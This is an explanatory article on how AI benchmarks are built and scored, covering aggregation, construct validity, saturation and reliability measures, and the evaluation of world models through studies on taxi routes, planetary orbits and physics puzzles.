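# The limits of aggregate AI benchmark scores and the design of benchmarks for physical-world modelling

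## What are benchmarks and world models?

In artificial intelligence, a *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. A model here means a trained program, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Most well-known benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics or programming. A smaller group covers the physical world, testing whether a model can predict where a rolling ball will end up or work out how an unfamiliar environment responds to its actions. Researchers often say that a model with this ability has a *world model*, a phrase they use in several senses.

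### The parts of a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and treats each as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only when the model's answer equals the stored one.

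A task consists of *items*, which are the individual questions, and an *answer format*, such as multiple choice or free text. Exact match is the most common metric, and 81% of the reviewed benchmarks use it for at least part of their scoring. Another language model grades some of the answers in 17% of the benchmarks, and people do so in 13%. The last step is *aggregation*, which combines the results on all the items into one number, the *aggregate score*. This is usually a plain average, so 950 right answers out of 1,000 give a score of 95%. Only 16% of the benchmarks add an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test. Without either, readers cannot tell whether a one-point lead is more than luck.

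*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A GSM8K score is evidence of mathematical reasoning only to the extent that the test's word problems require such reasoning. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is poor evidence of how well a model calculates with large numbers.

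A score can also rise for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. *Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Reusing published questions makes it more likely, and about 43% of the reviewed benchmarks took items from older benchmarks. A *shortcut* is a pattern in the test that lets a model answer correctly without that ability. If every film of an impossible event had a flicker where an editor had cut it, a model could identify the impossible films by the flicker alone.

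*Saturation* is the state of a benchmark on which the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. *IntPhys 2* (2025), for example, is the successor to a test of physical understanding that had reached this state. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose a way to measure how far the process has gone. They take the gap between the best score and the fifth-best, s₁ − s₅, and divide it by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the amount that chance alone could produce on a test of that size:

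R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n ]

Here n is the number of questions. The usual formula divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root so that a few very large tests do not dominate the comparison. The saturation index is then exp(−R²). It equals 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows. On a test of 10,000 questions where the top five models score between 93% and 95%, the standard error is about 3.4 points, R is about 0.6 and the index is 0.70, the level at which Akhtar and colleagues begin to call saturation high. If the fifth model had scored 85%, the index would be below 0.01.

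Of the 60 text benchmarks in the paper, 29 had an index value of 0.7 or higher. Models may not have mastered all 29, because the index measures only how closely their scores cluster. Five models stuck at 30% would also produce a high value, which the paper distinguishes from saturation and calls stagnation. Saturation also differs from reaching human level, since two models can both outscore people and still have scores that are reliably far apart.

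Researchers compare a model's score with a *human baseline*, the result people achieved. This baseline depends on who took the test and how the researchers combined their answers. Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, gave each question in their human sample to three online workers and kept the majority answer, so their baseline reflects the combined answers of three people rather than the performance of a typical person.

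The *harness* is the software around a model during a test. It controls what the model receives, what it can remember and which tools it can use. In a maze, a harness that stores a map of the squares already visited makes the test easier than one that passes on only the latest picture, even though the maze and the model are the same.

### Environment dynamics and world models

A covered pot of water on a lit stove gets hotter even if nobody touches it. Turning the knob down slows the heating, and lifting the lid lets steam escape. The rules by which an environment's state changes, on its own or in response to actions, are called the *environment dynamics*. A *world model* is a model's internal or explicit representation of these dynamics, which it can use for prediction and planning. A cook relies on something similar when turning down the heat before the pot boils over.

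The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by acting and receiving rewards. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that builds software for generating 3D environments, lays it out in plain terms. The *state* is the full description of the situation, including the temperature of the water. An *observation* is the part that reaches the agent, here a closed lid and perhaps a wisp of steam. An *action* is whatever the agent does about it. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, write the world model itself as a probability distribution:

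p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

A world model estimates how likely each possible next state, next observation and reward r is, given the present state s and an action a. The agent cannot see the water in a covered pot, so it has to infer the state from its past observations and actions. Two covered pots may look identical although one has been on the flame for a minute and the other for ten. A program that used only the current picture would have to make the same prediction for both.

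World Labs traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. The idea entered neural-network research around 1990, when Jürgen Schmidhuber described a control system with an added module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018, David Ha and Schmidhuber brought it into modern deep learning with agents that could train entirely inside simulations generated by a learned network.

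Since then, the term "world model" has taken on broader meanings. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a computer-vision researcher may rate a world model by how good its images look, while a reinforcement-learning researcher rates it by whether an agent performs better with it, so their results are hard to compare. Distinguishing between video generators, predictors that work on compressed representations, and what a language model has learned implicitly clears up much of the confusion.

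A video generator produces the future as pictures. Some generators turn a text description into a finished clip, while others respond to a user's controls as they run. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's newest interactive generator as real-time "world simulation" with advanced physics. That label is open to dispute, since World Labs classes the previous version, Genie 3, as a renderer, a system that outputs what a viewer would see without an explicit account of what is there. A generated city can look perfect from the air but become incoherent when someone tries to drive through it. *LaLa-World* (2026) explains that planning with such a system also takes a lot of computation, because the system must generate the future in full visual detail for each course of action being compared.

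Predictors on compressed representations avoid that computation. The best-known family is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network, the encoder, turns each video frame into a list of numbers. A second network predicts the list for the next moment from the current list and a proposed action. For the pot, the numbers might record the rattling lid but omit the pattern on the kitchen tiles. To plan, the software tries many sequences of actions in this compressed form, compares each predicted end state with the encoded goal, carries out the first step of the best sequence, and then plans again. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes how an additional variable can stand for whatever remains undetermined, so that one predictor can represent several compatible futures without generating images of any of them.

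The approach has made quick progress in robot control. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports 89.7% success on tasks that involve physical contact, against 28.6% for earlier models of this family. On long sequences of steps, success rose from 10.9% to 46.2%, so the model still fails more than half the time. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) identifies the approach's main weakness as its dependence on the compressed form keeping the causes that matter for the task. If the encoder discards those causes, planning cannot make up for the loss.

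A language model may learn to represent an environment during training, even though its designers built no component for that purpose. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, discuss a network that predicts moves in Othello. Researchers found a fairly simple function that reads the board position from the network's internal activity. Li and colleagues base their definition on this kind of finding. Under their definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function can recover a simplified state of the world from its internal activity. They add conditions to exclude trivial cases, such as those where the same function could have read the state straight from the input data. Their definition covers the representation of states but leaves the effects of actions for later work, so it is narrower than the formula above.

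They also do not infer a world model from accuracy. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a long table of move sequences, and few people would say it had a model of the game. This matters for every benchmark discussed below, because benchmarks score outputs. A high score shows that a model predicted well on the test items, but whether it will predict well in different situations depends on how it arrived at its answers. To find that out, a researcher needs to either examine the inside of the network or use test items that a lookup table could not cover.

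### Judging, generating and acting

Tests of physical knowledge differ in what the model has to do. In a *judging* test, the model receives a whole event, such as a film in which a cook lifts the lid from a boiling pot and no steam comes out, and rates whether it could happen. In a *generating* test, it receives only the beginning, up to when the lid starts to rattle, and must produce what happens next. In an *acting* test, it controls the burner, and its score depends on whether the pot boils over.

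Judging tests came from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that break their expectations. In 2018, Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues adapted the method for machines in IntPhys, later revised as *IntPhys 2019*. A model taking the test rates the plausibility of matched videos of possible and impossible events. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) lists IntPhys as the earliest of the physical reasoning benchmarks it reviews.

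A year later, *PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark in which an agent must act to solve physics puzzles. It draws on the puzzles that psychologists set for children, crows and apes, and uses a two-dimensional simulated world of balls and bars. Each puzzle has a goal, such as making a green ball touch a blue wall. The agent chooses the position and size of one new ball (two in the harder tier), and then the simulation runs without further interference. If the attempt fails, the scene resets and the agent tries again. Some test puzzles are variations on training puzzles, while others belong to types the agent has never met.

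The PHYRE score shows how much the choice of aggregation rule can affect a result. Bakhtin and colleagues record the percentage of puzzles solved within k attempts, for every k from 1 to 100, and average these percentages with weights of log(k + 1) − log(k). Early attempts therefore count most, and the first ten carry about half the total weight. An agent that solves every puzzle on its second attempt scores 85%, the same as an agent that solves 85% of the puzzles on its first attempt and never solves the rest.

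PHYRE also shows what a harness does. The agent receives a grid of 256 by 256 cells, each marked with one of seven values for the kind of object there. It does not receive exact positions, masses and speeds, which a human observer could not read off a scene either. *DeepPHY* (2025) reused the puzzles for vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, but replaced the free choice of position and size with a limited set of options. Scores from the two set-ups are therefore not directly comparable, even though the puzzles are the same.

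The generating approach grew out of programs that predict the next frames of a video. In *Physion* (2021), Bear, Wang and colleagues moved it towards human judgement by showing people and models the start of a simulated scene and asking whether two marked objects would touch. They required a yes or no rather than a generated video because matching images would penalise any model that, like a person, ignores visual detail irrelevant to the outcome. Newer benchmarks in this line score the generated video.

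Each approach has limits. Riochet and colleagues concede that a system could be excellent at spotting impossible events and still be unable to use that knowledge. Tests that require a system to act come closer to measuring use, but *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, argues that task success mixes the accuracy of a world model with the skill of the planner that searches through it, and that a planner can even benefit from the model's errors. A benchmark's format also limits which models it can test. A video generator that outputs only pixels gives a standard planner no internal states to work with, and tests that score video exclude JEPA-style predictors because they don't produce any.

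## What does a single benchmark score hide?

An aggregate score records how many questions a model answered correctly and discards which ones. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 250 on each of four skills, and two models take it with these results:

| Skill | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 98% | 60% |
| Reading | 96% | 66% |
| Spatial layout | 66% | 96% |
| Physical prediction | 60% | 98% |
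| **Average** | **80%** | **80%** |

Models A and B both answer 800 questions correctly. Someone who wants invoices checked should choose A and someone who wants a robot's movements planned should choose B, but the equal averages don't show this. The averages also depend on the mix of questions. If the test had 500 arithmetic questions and divided the other 500 equally among the remaining skills, A would score 86% and B 73% without either model changing. Real tests are lopsided in this way too. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge, according to The Conversation (2026).

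Leading models can also have opposite strengths. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven leading models on about 100 programming tasks in unfamiliar codebases. The two best, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six. Across all the tasks, the correlation between their scores was only 0.42, where 1 would mean the scores rose and fell together perfectly.

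*LUCA* (2026) found a similar split between prediction and diagnosis, two skills that are more relevant to world models and that a single score would merge. Models had to predict how simulated organisms would behave and, in some conditions, diagnose what was wrong with them. On organisms of medium difficulty, the best prediction score was 1.4 times the worst, while the best diagnosis score was seven times the worst. On the diseased organisms in that tier, Claude Sonnet predicted best and Claude Opus diagnosed best. Each condition had only 20 organisms, so the order of two models with close scores could be due to chance, but the difference between the two ratios is probably too large for that.

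An average can also hide a difference in overall strength if the test is too easy. Two models from the Qwen family scored 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, a materials-science test near saturation. Their scores were 18.7 points apart on the harder test that *FrontierMat* (2026) introduced.

### How benchmark papers define and sample an ability

Publishing the four separate scores would solve the problem in the made-up test, but only because its makers had decided in advance which skills it contained. The review by Bean and colleagues shows how often the makers of real benchmarks leave that undecided. The review began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and the language model GPT-4o mini narrowed them to 522. Then 29 specialists kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark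 or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

Two specialists worked separately on 46 of the papers. Their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged a moderate 0.52, where 1 is perfect, so the percentages are best treated as approximate.

About 78% of the papers defined the ability they tested. Nearly half of those definitions were contested. Researchers disagree, for example, about what "harmlessness" covers. In 61% of the benchmarks, the ability combined several skills. An agent's competence, for example, includes recognising what a user wants and producing output in the right form, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

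The choice of questions was often weaker than the definition. A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions that could test the ability. Some 12% of the benchmarks took all their questions from whatever dataset was easy to obtain, which may not be representative. Only 17% used any random sampling. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% offered any evidence that the test measured what its makers said it did.

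Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the ability being tested and score its components separately. They should remove or control for unrelated demands, such as the strict output formats that 21% of the benchmarks required. (The reverse problem, image questions that a model can answer from the text alone, matters a great deal for physical benchmarks.) They should sample questions that represent the whole range of the task, state the limits of any reused data, and keep some questions private to guard against contamination. They should also report uncertainty, study models' errors, and argue explicitly for the test's construct validity. The arithmetic of combining scores needs checking too, since Physics-IQ, a benchmark for generated video, has had errors at that step.

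The review applies this advice to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A model can get a problem wrong by misreading it, reasoning badly or making an arithmetic error, and the score is the same in each case. Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much each problem demands of each skill, and accepting a mathematical expression as the answer for the scoring software to evaluate, which would remove arithmetic from the test. They still judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics, but they object to treating it as a measure of "logical reasoning" in general.

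The review covers only conference papers, but as of 2026 AI companies publish many prominent benchmarks themselves, without peer review. Those benchmarks may be better or worse than the ones in the review's sample.

### Inferring abilities from many scores

If one test measures an ability unreliably, several tests together may measure it better. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, develops this idea with methods from psychology, where researchers have long had to measure traits they cannot observe directly. The tests must meet two conditions. *Convergent validity* requires that tests of the same ability agree, so that models which do well on one mathematics test tend to do well on another. *Discriminant validity* requires that tests of the same ability agree more with each other than with tests of different abilities. If mathematics scores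 correlated as strongly with history scores as with each other, the tests would provide no evidence of a separate mathematical ability, only of a general tendency to do well on benchmarks.

The simplest mathematical form of this idea is the *latent factor model*:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's scores on p tests, and f is a shorter list of its k underlying abilities, called *factors*. L is a p-by-k table whose entries, called *loadings*, give how strongly each test depends on each ability. The error, e, includes the effects of bad luck and badly worded questions. Convergent validity means that two mathematics tests, a and b, both have positive loadings on the mathematics factor. Discriminant validity means that a history test, d, has a lower loading on that factor than either a or b.

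A small example shows what this adds to an average. Take two tests of word problems and two of physical prediction, with these loadings:

| Test | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Word problems 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Physical prediction 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Physical prediction 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Suppose we measure abilities and scores as distances from the average model, and ignore error. A model that is one unit above average in mathematics and one below in physics has f = (1, −1), and its four scores are 0.8, 0.6, −0.6 and −0.8, which average zero. A model with the opposite profile also averages zero, as does a model that is average at everything. The factor model distinguishes these three models because it uses the pattern of their scores.

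In practice researchers know only x, for many models, and have to estimate L and f from how the scores vary together. Kearns discusses two attempts. Burnell and colleagues fitted three factors to the results of 29 language models on 34 tasks. The most important factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count, the number of adjustable values in its network. Ilić and Gignac used 591 models and tried to fit a set of abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, but could not get an acceptable fit. The version that did fit had a single general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores.

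Kearns argues that the dominant factor in both results largely reflects model size, though the results could also mean that language models have something like general intelligence. Bigger models do better on nearly every test, so scores on all the tests will correlate in a sample that mixes small and large models, even if the tests involve separate abilities. This problem hardly arises in tests of people, because people have no equivalent of a parameter count.

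Computer scientists have approached the same problem from the other side, starting with size. Ruan and colleagues predict a model's score b on a benchmark with

b ≈ σ(βᵀs + α), where s ≈ t log(c) + v

Here c is the amount of computation used in training, and s is a list of abilities that each grow with the logarithm of c. Models in the same family share t and v. Each benchmark has its own β and α, and the function σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. To find s, Ruan and colleagues use principal component analysis, which compresses a table of scores into the few combinations that preserve most of its variation. This method has no counterpart to e, so if a benchmark has a faulty answer key, the fault's effect on the scores is treated as evidence about ability.

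Kearns's *structured capabilities model* combines the two approaches, so that size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores with some error. Kearns fitted all three models to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores. The combined model described the data more economically than the plain factor model and predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law approach. The dominant factor also disappeared. These results are good evidence that a general factor in benchmark scores need not be a general ability. The remaining abilities are still only patterns in the scores of one population of models. That population changes every few months, and companies may withhold their weaker models from it.

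### Best performance and dependable performance

Averages hide variation between attempts as well as between skills. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. For example, two models might each score 97%, one because it always fails the same 3% of questions and the other because it has a 3% chance of failing any question on any attempt. If they answer every question four times, the first gets 97% of the questions right all four times, while the second gets only about 89% (0.97⁴).

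*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this difference. Google researchers wrote its 544 questions to be easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with one original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, 2026).

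The benchmark's scores rest on two measures with confusingly similar names. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k are. For a single question that a model gets right with probability p on each attempt, they are:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

A model that is right half the time has a 94% chance of answering correctly at least once in four attempts (pass@4) and a 6% chance of answering correctly all four times (pass^4). The main score of Humanity's First Exam extends pass^4 to families of four questions. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers every question correctly on all four attempts, 16 correct answers in total.

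The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try and could solve every family when given four attempts. On the strict measure, those five averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. Even that model could solve nearly every family at least once, so most of its failures came from inconsistency.

The drop from 97% to 86% shows that the leading models' errors cluster. The strict measure requires 16 right answers. If every answer had the same 3% risk of error and the errors were *independent*, meaning that one wrong answer makes another no more likely, the chance of getting all 16 right would be 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The leading models reached 86%, so the same questions, or questions in the same family, must go wrong repeatedly, which leaves more of the other families free of error. The 86% figure is also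 close to 0.97⁵, the chance of five independent right answers in a row, but this is a coincidence.

The benchmark counts repeated successes directly instead of calculating them from the single-try score, so it does not need to assume independence. That assumption would be odd here anyway, because the variants of a question deliberately share its logic. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the error margins account for this by resampling whole families of related questions 10,000 times, so that four related questions do not count as four separate pieces of evidence.

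Whether errors cluster matters to anyone using a model for long tasks. Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks once the errors accumulate. If errors were independent, a 97% accurate model's chance of success would fall below 50% at 23 steps. If they were clustered, the model would complete some long tasks without trouble and fail others almost every time, and repeating a failed step would help less. Users cannot tell from the average which case applies to them.

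Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions (316 of 544) included images. Mistakes about position, direction or path made up 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounted objects made up 23%. Giving models more time to reason improved their answers far less on images than on text. A model that misreads a scene reasons from the wrong facts, which is a particular concern for tests of physical prediction because most of them use pictures or video.

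### Selecting questions that models fail

Kelly and colleagues tried each original question four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong, so the 97% does not estimate how often models are right about easy questions in general. They also had four people answer each question, and at least three had to be right. The people averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' single-attempt scores.

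Humanity's Last Exam, the expert test that the newer one's name alludes to, filtered its questions much more harshly. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to its 2,500 questions, and according to an account from the University of Sydney (2026), the organisers rejected any question that a leading model could answer. As a result, the best score at launch in early 2025 was only 8.3%, by OpenAI's o1 (Live Science, *Acing this new AI exam*). Many other popular tests had scores above 90% at the time.

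First, such a filter exaggerates differences between old and new models. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions and the best existing model can answer 800 of them. The filter removes those 800, and the model scores 0% on the 200 that remain. A year later, a new model can answer 900 of the original questions, including all those its predecessor could. It scores 50% on the filtered test. The filter has turned a 10-point improvement on the questions specialists thought worth asking into a 50-point one. Real models' answers can change from one attempt to the next, which is one reason the first scores were above zero.

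The Conversation reported that the top score had reached 38.3% by January 2026, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, using tools. The rise reflects a real gain in ability, because models now correctly answer most of a set of questions that all models failed two years earlier. But the size of the rise is weak evidence of how much better models have become at expert questions in general. Part of the rise may come from the tools, which are part of the harness.

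The filter also raises the proportion of questions with wrong answer keys. If the stored answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question stays in. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys and models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter leaves 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so the proportion of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%. The organisers had specialists check for such errors, but some got through. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 whose stored answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

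Those 99 were text-only questions that required several steps of reasoning, so the rate for the whole exam may differ. On a test with that rate, a model that was always right would score 84%. A model that scored higher would be reproducing some of the key's mistakes, perhaps because it had seen them in training. Selecting questions that models fail is still a reasonable way to build a test hard enough to separate the best models. The resulting scores are useful for comparing models that had no part in the selection, but much less useful for judging how far any of them is from mastering a subject.

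### Which questions an index can answer

Even so, there are good reasons to keep aggregate scores. One is that scores based on more questions are more precise. The standard error of a score p on n questions is roughly √[p(1 − p)/n]. For a model that scores 80%, this is 1.3 points on 1,000 questions, 2.5 points on 250 and 10 points on 16. Splitting a test into many skills gives more detail about a model but makes each score less precise, so a large gap on a small set of questions may be due to chance.

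A second reason is that benchmark scores tend to rise together. Kearns discusses two studies that used factor analysis, and the average correlation between pairs of tests was 0.56 in one and 0.73 in the other. Someone who knows how a model did on several tests can therefore make a fair guess about the next one. But a correlation of 0.73 means that one test accounts for only about half the variation in another, and a correlation of 0.56 means less than a third. Both studies also included models of very different sizes, which tends to raise correlations. The correlations are probably weaker among the few leading models that people choose between.

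The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, uses this shared variation to merge many benchmarks into one scale. The formula for b above shows how such a scale can work if s is a single number. Each benchmark has its own difficulty and steepness, each model has one ability, and software fits these values to all the known scores. Researchers can then compare two models that took different tests, provided that enough other models link those tests. This is useful when benchmarks saturate within a year or two and researchers have to replace them.

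An index of this kind tracks progress over time better than any single benchmark. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous high, and judged that progress had run ahead of the earlier trend. No single test could support that comparison, because one hard enough for the newest models would have been almost useless for those of 2024. A wide gap on an index can also show that one model is stronger overall than another. That comparison is still useful if Kearns is right that the common factor mostly reflects size, because readers can use it without knowing why one model is stronger.

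An index is much less useful for choosing between models with similar scores. Later in November, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. On the strict measure of Humanity's First Exam, however, Astra scored 92.4% and Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. For someone who needs simple visual questions answered correctly every time, that difference of almost 19 points matters more than the tie.

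An index also cannot reveal an ability that its component tests leave out. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests in its Intelligence Index, under the headings of knowledge work, coding, science and general. The index has no heading for predicting physical events. Including a few questions on this would barely change the total. In Humanity's First Exam, for example, only 16 of the 544 questions are in the category for common sense and physical reasoning, which covers gravity and the persistence of hidden objects. A model that got all 16 wrong and everything else right would score 97%.

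## Why test physical prediction directly?

General indexes contain few physical questions, which is one reason to test physical prediction separately. Three other reasons would hold even if the indexes contained more. A model can predict each next step without a correct picture of the whole environment, an agent can win a game from memory, and robots depend on predictions about situations too rare to affect an average.

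### Few questions about moving objects

Physics exams don't test physical prediction directly. An exam question about a thrown ball usually states the speed and angle, so a model can answer it with algebra. Someone trying to catch the ball has to judge both by eye and has no time to calculate.

Most visual benchmarks test whether a model can identify what is shown, not whether it can predict what happens next. Only four of the 23 earlier benchmarks compared by Gao and colleagues include any task that involves predicting the next state. The comparison leaves out specialist benchmarks such as Physion and PHYRE, so it shows only that general visual benchmarks rarely test prediction.

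This neglect matters only if general scores are a poor guide to physical ability. *WorldBench* (2026) offers some evidence that they are. On its questions that require answers in words, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored about 50%, which the paper describes as only slightly better than chance. GLM 4.1V, an open model with 9 billion parameters, scored 46%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 37%. But these few 2025 models are not enough to establish how closely general scores and physical scores are related.

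### Correct turns without a correct map

Accuracy on the next step is weak evidence of a world model, as Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Two positions may also allow the same next move and differ only many moves later, so a good test has to compare long continuations.

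They built such a test from New York taxi records. They turned journeys into lists of compass directions, using a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One set of routes followed the shortest paths, a second followed the shortest paths after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third followed random paths. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on each set to predict the next direction. The models never saw the map, but 96% to 99% of the routes they produced for new journeys were valid. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

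Vafa and colleagues then measured two more properties. For *compression*, they compared pairs of routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination, so the same continuations are legal after both. The score is the share of pairs for which the model accepts the same continuations after both routes. For *distinction*, they compared routes that end in different situations. When the model accepts a continuation after only one of the two routes, the score (a precision) is how often that continuation is legal after that route but not the other. Finally, they added detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination.

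| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours per turn | Valid routes, 10% detours per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest paths, altered lengths | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

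The random-walk model did best, but when Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by 6,400 of its journeys, streets ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. They then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, which suggested that the model's errors were more than random slips.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a different explanation by examining that model's internal activity. For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, they could read the taxi's position from this activity with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the activity so that it represented the taxi at another intersection. The model's next turn was then correct for the new position in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with none without the edit. The model therefore contains a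 good map and uses it to choose turns.

The model represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its internal space. Its mistakes occur when the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for another overrides it, so the model picks a turn that would be legal elsewhere. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

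The same method met the 90% standard for reading positions at only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the model with altered lengths. Vafa and colleagues had recovered the position in more than 90% of examples from both models with another method, so the size of the contrast with the random-walk model depends on how researchers read the network. But the contrast fits the detour results, where performance collapsed in those two models and not in the random-walk model. All three models scored almost perfectly on legal next turns, so those scores did not show which one had learned the map. Poor behaviour is also hard to interpret, because a model can lack a map or use a good one unreliably.

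Language models can show the same mismatch. Vafa and colleagues gave several models puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues for both only 21% of the time. GPT-4 is long out of date, so this result doesn't show that current models have the mismatch.

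### Accurate orbits and the wrong force

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the ellipses they follow. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, which also explains falling apples and the tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained on orbits would make the same step from prediction to explanation.

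They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to continue them. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems. (R² measures how well predictions fit the data, and 1 is a perfect fit.) They then trained it further, on a limited number of correct examples, to output the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law this force is

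F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. To find the law implied by the model's answers, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, in which software searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance at all. A simple comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible.

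They also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of planets in five solar systems, with ten values of the force in each, and asked for the missing values. Most answers were poor. However, the prompt did not say that the values were forces, so the models had to recognise this as well as calculate the missing values.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the transformer's failure to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code. The codes started random, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not work out distances or forces.

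Liu and colleagues used plain numerical coordinates in a simplified version of the problem and added noise during training to make the model robust to its own errors. What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it received. With 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough for Newton's approach because they give the planet's location and velocity.

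The network that fitted ellipses made the better long-range predictions, so a benchmark that scored only accuracy would rank it first. But an ellipse describes the orbit of a planet attracted only by its own sun. If another star passed nearby, the ellipse would be wrong, while a force calculation could include the second star's pull. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based models will cope better with unfamiliar situations. If they are right, a test of physical prediction needs to include situations unlike those in the training data.

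### Memorised play and rare events

Game scores have a similar weakness. If a level always starts the same way and contains no randomness, replaying the button presses from one winning run will win it every time, even if the player can't predict what a different press would do.

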